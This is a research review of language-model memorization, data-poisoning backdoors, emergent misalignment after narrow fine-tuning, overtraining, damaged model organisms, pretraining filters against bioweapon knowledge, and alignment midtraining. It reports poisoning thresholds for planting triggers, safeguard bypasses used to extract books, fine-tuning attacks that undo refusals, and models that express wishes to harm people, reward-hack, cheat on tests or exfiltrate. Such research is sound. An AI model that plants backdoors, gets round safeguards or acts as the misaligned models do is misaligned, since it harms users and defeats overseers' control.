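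Researchers can therefore use a small model to estimate how much a larger one will memorize on average, but not which passages it will memorize. Neither result has been tested on another model family. Biderman and colleagues repeated their analysis only on the deduplicated Pythia models, and Lesci and colleagues used only those models. Hubble's 1B and 8B models would be a natural place to start such a test.

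### How many copies it takes

In ordinary training data, the text that appears most often also tends to be formulaic, so it's hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was repeated or because it was formulaic. Wei and colleagues separated these causes by inserting each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random. The texts included book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. They first deleted any matching documents from the original data so that the counts would be accurate.

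Hubble's core release has eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1B and 8B), two amounts of training data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and data with or without the insertions. Each model with insertions is used for many experiments at once. To check whether the experiments interfere with one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models, each with only one kind of inserted text (copyright, privacy or benchmarks), and got the same results as with the combined model.

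The 8B Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly every task, given the same number of copies of a text. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the training data. By that measure, 4 copies in 100 billion tokens are equivalent to 20 copies in 500 billion, at 0.04 copies per billion. But no Hubble model trained on 20 copies of any text. The experiment therefore shows that a text is memorized less when the training data is larger, but not that equal relative frequencies produce equal memorization.

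When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, an attacker who already had the rest of it could recover a missing detail from the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens with nearly 100% accuracy. Attacks were much less successful when the attacker had only the person's name. Paraphrasing the biographies didn't prevent recovery, and at high copy counts an 8B model trained on paraphrases was more vulnerable to name-only attacks than the one trained on identical copies. The standard test would not detect this kind of memorization, because the model has learned the facts rather than a fixed string.

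For benchmark questions, by contrast, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks, but the benefit rarely extended to unseen questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, memorizing questions in one format could reduce accuracy on the same questions in another.

### Whether poisoning results contradict Hubble

An attacker might poison a model's training data by planting documents that give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600M to 13B parameters, with three seeds for each setting. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor and 100 were not. The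 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600M model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the 13B model's.

This appears to contradict Hubble. If only relative frequency mattered, the 13B model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the 600M model. The larger models had more data to dilute the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, as Hubble's size comparison shows. These two effects may have cancelled out.

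That can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and 250 documents still worked across this fourfold range. The number needed therefore can't be strictly proportional to the data. Since 100 documents failed even with the least data, proportionality would have required more than 400 with the most. The results still fit a weaker kind of dilution. If the number needed grew with the square root of the data, it might rise from 110 to 220, and 250 would be enough in both cases. Hubble's results are compatible with weaker dilution too.

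The two studies also measured different kinds of learning. All 250 poisoned documents taught the same simple response to the same trigger. Dilution in Hubble is clearest for texts with only a few copies, where the model has to learn particular wording from a handful of examples. With 256 copies, close to the number of poisoned documents, even the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens shows very strong signs of memorization. The measurements don't really conflict, although broad summaries of them do. A larger dataset gives some protection to a private document that appears four times, but much less against an attacker who can plant a few hundred documents.

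The poisoning result has held in several other settings. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9B Pythia model from its halfway checkpoint and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment is a rare test on a production model, though it covers only fine-tuning.

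Later studies have found limits on when a constant number of poisoned examples is enough. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which also concerns fine-tuning, 1,500 poisoned examples remained effective with up to 400,000 clean ones. With 500 poisoned examples, more clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. A constant number may therefore work only above some minimum. Oddly, some clean data was also necessary, as Gemma 3 4B didn't learn the behaviour at all from 15,000 poisoned examples alone.

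More complicated behaviours may need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that affects how a model acts as an agent. Poison made up 0.01% of the pretraining data, almost three times the share that 250 documents made up in the 600M model's usual data. After post-training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. These runs used a single seed. Souly and colleagues had already said that agentic backdoors might require more data.

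Testing only the base model can also underestimate or overestimate how strong a poisoning attack will be after post-training. With 0.1% poison, the agentic backdoor's success rate rose from 0.2% after pretraining to 22.5% after SFT (counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts triggered it). By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that SFT weakened the effect of poison meant to make a model favour one named entity over another, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65M parameters and under 15% at 1.3B.

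### Data order and unlearning

Hubble also helps settle the disagreement about whether data order affects memorization. The Pythia paper found almost no effect, while Lesci and colleagues found that models retained recent text best. Wei and colleagues tested this directly by training six 1B models with the inserted texts confined to a particular half or quarter of training. The model that trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end. The one that trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that trained on them throughout.

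This result supports Lesci and colleagues, and the design is stronger than theirs because the researchers controlled the timing. It also undermines a suggestion that Biderman and colleagues based on the Pythia paper's result. They proposed putting sensitive text early in training so that developers could check for memorization before using the whole training budget. In Hubble, moving the text early changes the outcome, so an early check would raise false alarms. Putting sensitive text first still looks like good advice, but because the model may forget it. The timing experiment has not yet been repeated at other model sizes, since all six models have 1B parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

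If a developer discovers sensitive text only after training, unlearning it takes less compute than retraining the model. Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. They split the texts with 256 copies into two halves and tried to remove one while keeping the other. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never trained on the first half, with nothing else changed. All three methods fell short of this. They weakened the model's memory of the targeted texts, but also its memory of similar texts in the other half and its performance on texts it had never seen. Such damage could also distort the unlearning test that Matlin and colleagues used.

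### Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest method checks whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training text. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

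Some early tests overstated how well methods could detect whether a text was in a model's training data. One benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff date as training texts and later articles as the comparison, so a method could succeed by recognizing dates. Pythia allowed a fairer test because its developers had split training and test data at random. On that split, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that most methods were barely better than guessing.

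These attacks may have been too simple. Stronger attacks involve training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models of 10M to 1B parameters, with more than 20 billion tokens of training data. The attacks worked, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Stronger attacks therefore help somewhat, but few people have the compute to run them on a large model.

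Hubble shows that the number of copies matters much more. The table gives the best AUC among four simple attacks on the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

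The weak Pythia result for text that appears once has held in a model from another family that trained on more text. A researcher who suspects that one forum post taught a closed model to cheat can't expect to confirm that the post was in its training data, but could search for the post in the training data of a fully open suite.

### Books in large and production models

Copyright lawsuits have made books the best-studied case of memorization in large models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments to test 14 open-weight models for memorization of 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it could reproduce almost word for word.

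Repetition probably explains much of this difference, because famous books appear online in many copies and long quotations. Hubble provides some support for this. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books with the same range of copy counts, the 1B model memorized both about equally well, and the 8B model memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Outsiders can't check whether repetition explains the Harry Potter result, since Meta hasn't released Llama's training data.

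*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book's opening when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Attempts to recover a longer part of a book did not always succeed. This is some evidence that production models also memorize text verbatim, but it can't show how common such memorization is, because a model trained to refuse these requests may refuse whether or not it has memorized the book.

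## Fine-tuning side effects tested across sizes and families

Fine-tuning experiments take far less compute than memorization experiments, most of which depend on a whole pretraining run. A few thousand examples and a few dozen training steps can visibly change how a small model behaves. But the change depends on the starting model, the learning rate, the size of the LoRA adapter (the added weights) and the dataset, so a side effect that appears in one 8B model may not appear in another.

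### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the study's 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

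Models trained on insecure code often gave incoherent answers. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues (2025) addressed this by building new datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. Many later studies of open models use these datasets. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with examples of reward hacking.

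To compare sizes and families, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Each fine-tuned version completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after training on secure code and reaching for a gun after training on insecure code. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower each model's insecure-code version scored than its secure-code version.

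| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| The other models | 4B to 120B | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-4o lost 2.38 points. Larger models lost more overall (*r* = 0.67), but the few above 200B account for most of that correlation. An earlier study of models from 1B to 32B found the opposite trend, though it was not significant.

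The models also differed in learning rate, which Schreiber and Goldstein set for each model by a rule of thumb. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task. They used the same adapter rank throughout, so their results don't show whether a larger adapter would have misaligned the smaller models.

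The dataset matters at least as much. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became significantly misaligned, even the small ones. In a study they cite, training on medical data made about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers misaligned, but at most 9% of Qwen3-8B's. Training on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. However, many of the 240 sentences concern harm and safety, so a model that has only learned to give reckless medical advice may score badly on them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, only 7 of the 12 models got worse.

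Even the format of the training data has a large effect on how a model generalizes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by about half on average. In a simpler experiment, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with the final result in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence in the same place raised the figure from 10.3% to 62.5%, which nobody has explained.

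Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early. In five of the seven insecure-code runs that became misaligned, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before they detected any misalignment. Some misalignment may have been present earlier, since they counted a checkpoint as safe if the difference was not statistically significant. Early stopping worked much worse for medical advice, where no model reached 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, it became more misaligned as its training loss fell, and no learning-rate schedule they tried gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same loss. Early stopping may help only when the task is very different from the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

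### Misbehaviour or incoherence

A model damaged by fine-tuning can produce alarming sentences without any consistent tendency to misbehave. Researchers usually address this by having a judge model score each answer separately for alignment and coherence, then counting only answers that are both misaligned and coherent. Li and colleagues' coherence prompt allows a score of 100 even for an answer that is completely wrong or that a mean person might give.

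Including incoherent answers in the denominator can change which model looks more misaligned. In a hypothetical example, a small model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 6 are coherent but misaligned. Its misalignment rate is 6% of all answers but 10% of coherent ones. A large model that gives 100 coherent answers, 8 of them misaligned, has a rate of 8% either way. It looks worse than the small model when all answers are counted, but better when only coherent ones are.

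Experiments that use a coherence score still need a control, because harmless data can also shift a model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Without the upvoted answers as a control, a researcher would have attributed all the misalignment to bad advice.

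Judges also make mistakes. Li and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That is high enough for comparing averages over many answers, but too low for deciding whether a single answer is misaligned.

### Fully open models and pretraining data

Li and colleagues included one fully open model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. After training on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned and coherent answers 4.48% of the time. The researchers then looked for a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with misaligned answers. An earlier study had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different datasets, which suggested a common mechanism.

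In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The same starting model can therefore become misaligned in at least two ways, and a fix developed on one dataset may worsen misalignment caused by another.

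One of their findings does hold across families. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, covering Qwen, Gemma and Olmo, the fine-tuned model gave more misaligned answers to prompts that more closely resembled the training data. They measured resemblance by comparing the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, and the average correlation between distance from the training data and misalignment was −0.73. The models ranged only from 14B to 32B, so there is little evidence here about the effect of size.

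Evidence is mixed on whether pretraining data affects a model's susceptibility to misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different pretraining data, including one that saw extra text about aligned AI. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on each of three datasets, and no pretraining mixture consistently gave better protection. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did find an effect, using artificial tasks that each had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version. For the hardest task, the effect of narrow training on other domains, as a fraction of its effect in the trained domain, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 when more of the pretraining data showed the misaligned version.

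Nobody appears to have given a series of Pythia, OLMo or Olmicro checkpoints the same narrow fine-tuning to see which became most misaligned. The experiment would be inexpensive, but researchers would have to account for the fact that late checkpoints may react more strongly to any fine-tuning.

### Overtraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning. (Schreiber and Goldstein use "overtrained" to mean fine-tuned too much.) They fine-tuned a series of OLMo-1B checkpoints on instruction data, chose the best learning rate for each one, and averaged three runs. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint at 3 trillion scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to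 instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. The 3-trillion checkpoint performed roughly as well as the one at 1.5 trillion.

Because these checkpoints came from one run, they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models of 15M to 90M parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added random noise to the weights:

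new weights = trained weights + noise of a fixed size

The longer a model had been pretrained, the more its prediction error rose when it was perturbed with the noise or fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. At first, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more pretraining still gives a better fine-tuned model. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, and more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

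The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have trained long enough to show it. It had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the effect began in OLMo-1B at about 2,500. If the effect depends on this ratio, a 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. The Olmicro models are much closer to that point, with 2,000 tokens per parameter in pretraining alone, so anyone who fine-tunes them should compare the finished model with earlier checkpoints.

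Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the problem to the falling learning rate. SmolLM3-3B is a useful test because its learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that time and rose sharply when the rate began to fall, as did the amount it forgot in fine-tuning. Apertus 8B also became more sensitive when its rate fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models of 1B to 3B. The falling rate also doesn't obviously explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, since all of them ended at a rate of zero. The two accounts might still be compatible, because a longer run also spends longer at low learning rates.

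*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining could make OLMo checkpoints less stable when fine-tuned on GSM8K, so that a small disturbance changed the final model more.

The fine-tuning method can reduce the damage. At the same training loss, Rofin and colleagues' 1B models forgot less when the fine-tuning learning rate was low. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), mixing in pretraining text or switching to the new data gradually also helped. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes pretraining to make the model less sensitive, and includes tests on 60M models. None of these studies measured emergent misalignment, so it is still a guess that overtrained models also lose their safety training more easily.

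### Cooperation before and after post-training

Ordinary post-training can have side effects too. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model, the model after SFT, and an "aligned" model after DPO or reinforcement learning in each of seven lineages, including Olmo 3 7B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Tülu 3 8B. Copies of each checkpoint played each other in seven games, including one in which players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool. The games lasted 200 rounds, and players could see either the previous two rounds or the previous 40.

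With the longer history, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in the SFT models and 11 points in the aligned models. At each of the two later stages, cooperation fell more than in the base model in six of the seven lineages. The pattern holds fairly well across families, but none of the models is larger than 8B.

In the shared-pool game, base models contributed 57% to 60% of the time, whether a contributor got back 80% of the contribution or only 40%. The SFT models contributed 43% of the time at the higher return and 34% at the lower one. This doesn't show that post-training made the models selfish, since the base models may have been less sensitive to the payoffs. The design also magnifies small differences, because each model plays copies of itself and a slight tendency not to cooperate can build up over many rounds.

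### Traits that later training washes out

A trait installed by fine-tuning may disappear when the model trains on something else. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to take a philosophical view of impermanence. The training was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour in invented scenarios involving murder or exfiltration (smuggling out information). One version was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and the other had first trained on synthetic documents, a form of midtraining. The original model misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of these tests, and the SFT-only version in about 10%.

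Both versions were then trained on generic questions with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself. At its worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. Each result comes from a single seed.

The later training also repaired damage. SFT on answers written by Claude, Anthropic's model, had reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 70% to 46%. Training on another model's answers can thus harm a student's abilities as well as pass on the teacher's traits. The timing of the repair turned out to be crucial:

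| Training on Qwen's own answers | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | About 2% |
| Mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

The models in the table are de la Fuente and Conmy's own, which is why the first row differs slightly from the released version. All of these results come from Qwen models, so the side effects still need to be tested in other model families.

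Further training can also appear to remove an unwanted trait when it hasn't. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. Tests of whether a trait is gone should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data that produced it.

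In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models. The models seemed to recover very quickly, but most of this effect disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length.

### Damaged model organisms

A model organism is useful only if it is otherwise a fairly normal model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many are not otherwise normal. The team tested models with trained characters, models from AuditBench (a collection with hidden faults for auditors to find), and emergent misalignment models. Most kept good scores on MMLU, which a developer might check first, but no organism stayed close to its starting model on every test. The table lists the checks, along with limitations that researchers mostly pointed out in replies to the post.

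| Check | Damage it can reveal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Lost knowledge | Most organisms pass |
| IFEval | Failure to follow precise instructions | Some trained characters aren't supposed to follow them |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | A model pushed hard towards goodness will naturally refuse more |
| Prediction error on web text | Loss of general language ability | A poor measure for assistants |
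| Preference coherence | Inconsistent choices between outcomes | Its link to realistic behaviour is uncertain |
| Reading the outputs | Broken reasoning and leaked training text | Slow, and hard to turn into a score |

Preference coherence fell in almost every model organism, including emergent misalignment models of several sizes. Reading the outputs also showed that one AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before training. Someone who had worked on AuditBench replied that the team had deliberately trained these Qwen models without reasoning, and that its main results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the benchmark changes were small or expected, and didn't prevent researchers from studying emergent misalignment or extreme characters.

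The leaked training text is harder to dismiss. Some of the model organisms had learned their faults from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 outputs from the 14B Qwen versions, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of these, the mention was unrelated to the prompt 41% of the time, which works out to about 6% of all outputs.

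This is a particular problem for auditing research, which uses organisms to test whether investigators can discover a hidden fault. Another group replied that it had found similar leaks in many public organisms. Its method compares an organism with a trusted reference model and picks out text to which the organism assigns unusually high probability. An auditor with this tool detected 73% of the AuditBench faults on average. The tool could fail on a deceptive model that developed its fault in some other way, because such a model might leak nothing.

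## Changing the pretraining data and testing whether the effect lasts

Later training can remove a trait that fine-tuning added. A change to the pretraining data might last longer, because it affects what the model learns initially. To test this, researchers train pairs of models that differ only in part of their pretraining data, give both models the same post-training, and then try to undo the difference.

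### Removing dangerous knowledge

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, including someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Post-training can teach a model to withhold such help, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo this training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to misuse. It measured knowledge of this material with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself.

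To find the documents to remove, the researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on related subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the dataset. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as related to biothreats. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

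The models had the same 6.9B architecture as Pythia and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The control used all the data. For the strongly filtered model, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The weakly filtered model differed from it only in midtraining, where the classifier let through about half of the flagged documents. Both filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to match the control's token count.

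Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the control but above models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss in commonsense, text comprehension or knowledge outside biology.

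The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, about 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* puts the full training of a similar model at about 20,000 GPU-hours. An attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be finding good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This difficulty wouldn't stop an attacker who already had suitable papers.

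Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what they lacked. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology articles to midtraining, which often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

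They also found that filtering toxic text from pretraining didn't reliably make another group's models harder to misuse. They suspect filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from many sources. The failed attempts to filter traits out of SFT data fit this explanation.

### Filtering in smaller models and in practice

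Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering depends on model size. They trained models of 61M to 1.8B parameters, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge, and tried removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. They calculated that to predict medical text as well as the filtered 1.8B model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of that model's training compute with document filtering and less than 1/7,000 with token filtering.

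Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for the size test, though the largest model was still smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' models. Prediction error is only an indirect measure of ability, but the 1.8B models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which is evidence against the worry that a filtered model won't recognize what it should refuse.

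*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression by alternating normal training on filtered text with steps that made medical text less probable. At 1B parameters, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. The trade-off between resistance to this relearning and performance on other text also improved with model size.

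Developers already filter data for some released models, but outsiders often can't tell how much it helps. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the protein model ESM3-open and the genome model Evo 2 were trained without certain viral data. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its risky abilities, but without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it isn't clear how much protection the filter provided. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

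### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn to behave the same way, a possibility called self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four 6.9B models. The control reused the unfiltered pretraining checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance*, which saved most of the compute for one run. The second model trained on data with most of the text about AI removed. The third trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth trained on the same data plus a similar share of documents showing them behaving well.

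Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, the model might choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

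| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad examples harm. On questions with matching documents, the model trained on bad examples scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and on the others it did no worse than the control. The good examples had a large effect even on questions without matching documents. But those questions had the same two-choice format and also came from texts on AI safety, so they don't show how the model would behave on a different kind of task.

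All four models then went through SFT and DPO on data based on Olmo 3's. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the control chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples. The model with the bad examples ended up better than the control. This may be because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. However, adding the bad examples near the end of base training caused lasting harm.

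The good examples also worked when added late. One model was trained on 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, its misalignment rate was only 2 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on about ten times as many tokens of them, spread over the whole run. Researchers can therefore test such documents on an existing base model instead of repeating pretraining.

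Adding the good examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%. With the examples throughout training, scores fell by 11 points on both PIQA, a test of physical commonsense, and the easier ARC science questions. Chance may account for part of the difference, because each model had only one seed and the added documents also changed the order of the other data.

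### A test with a larger reasoning model

The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* did not include RLVR, and its models were too weak for realistic agent tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed both limitations. It used the same synthetic documents to train copies of a model the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

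On the original two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the 6.9B models. In chat tests, the two copies trained on extra documents usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy trained without them. In one of these tests, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the copy trained on documents about aligned AI. On agent tasks, which included programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

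The copy trained on bad examples improved in chat about as much as the copy trained on good ones, so the improvement probably came from training on documents about alignment, whether the examples were good or bad. Without this control, OpenAI might have concluded that the good examples caused the improvement. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily in later training.

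This is one of the few times a frontier developer has tested a finding from an open model suite, and most of the effect did not carry over. But OpenAI changed more than the size of the model. It midtrained on the synthetic documents without mixing in ordinary text, and it used no safety data in post-training. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would fail in a pipeline that also trains the model to behave well.

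### Stress-testing alignment midtraining

Alignment midtraining means training a model on alignment documents between pretraining and post-training. Its supporters hope that it will make up for gaps in post-training, which can't demonstrate good behaviour in every situation. In an experiment published by Anthropic, a model was trained on 41 million tokens of documents about its model spec, a description of how it should behave, and then fine-tuned for alignment on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. For every number of examples tested, it misbehaved less than a model given only the fine-tuning.

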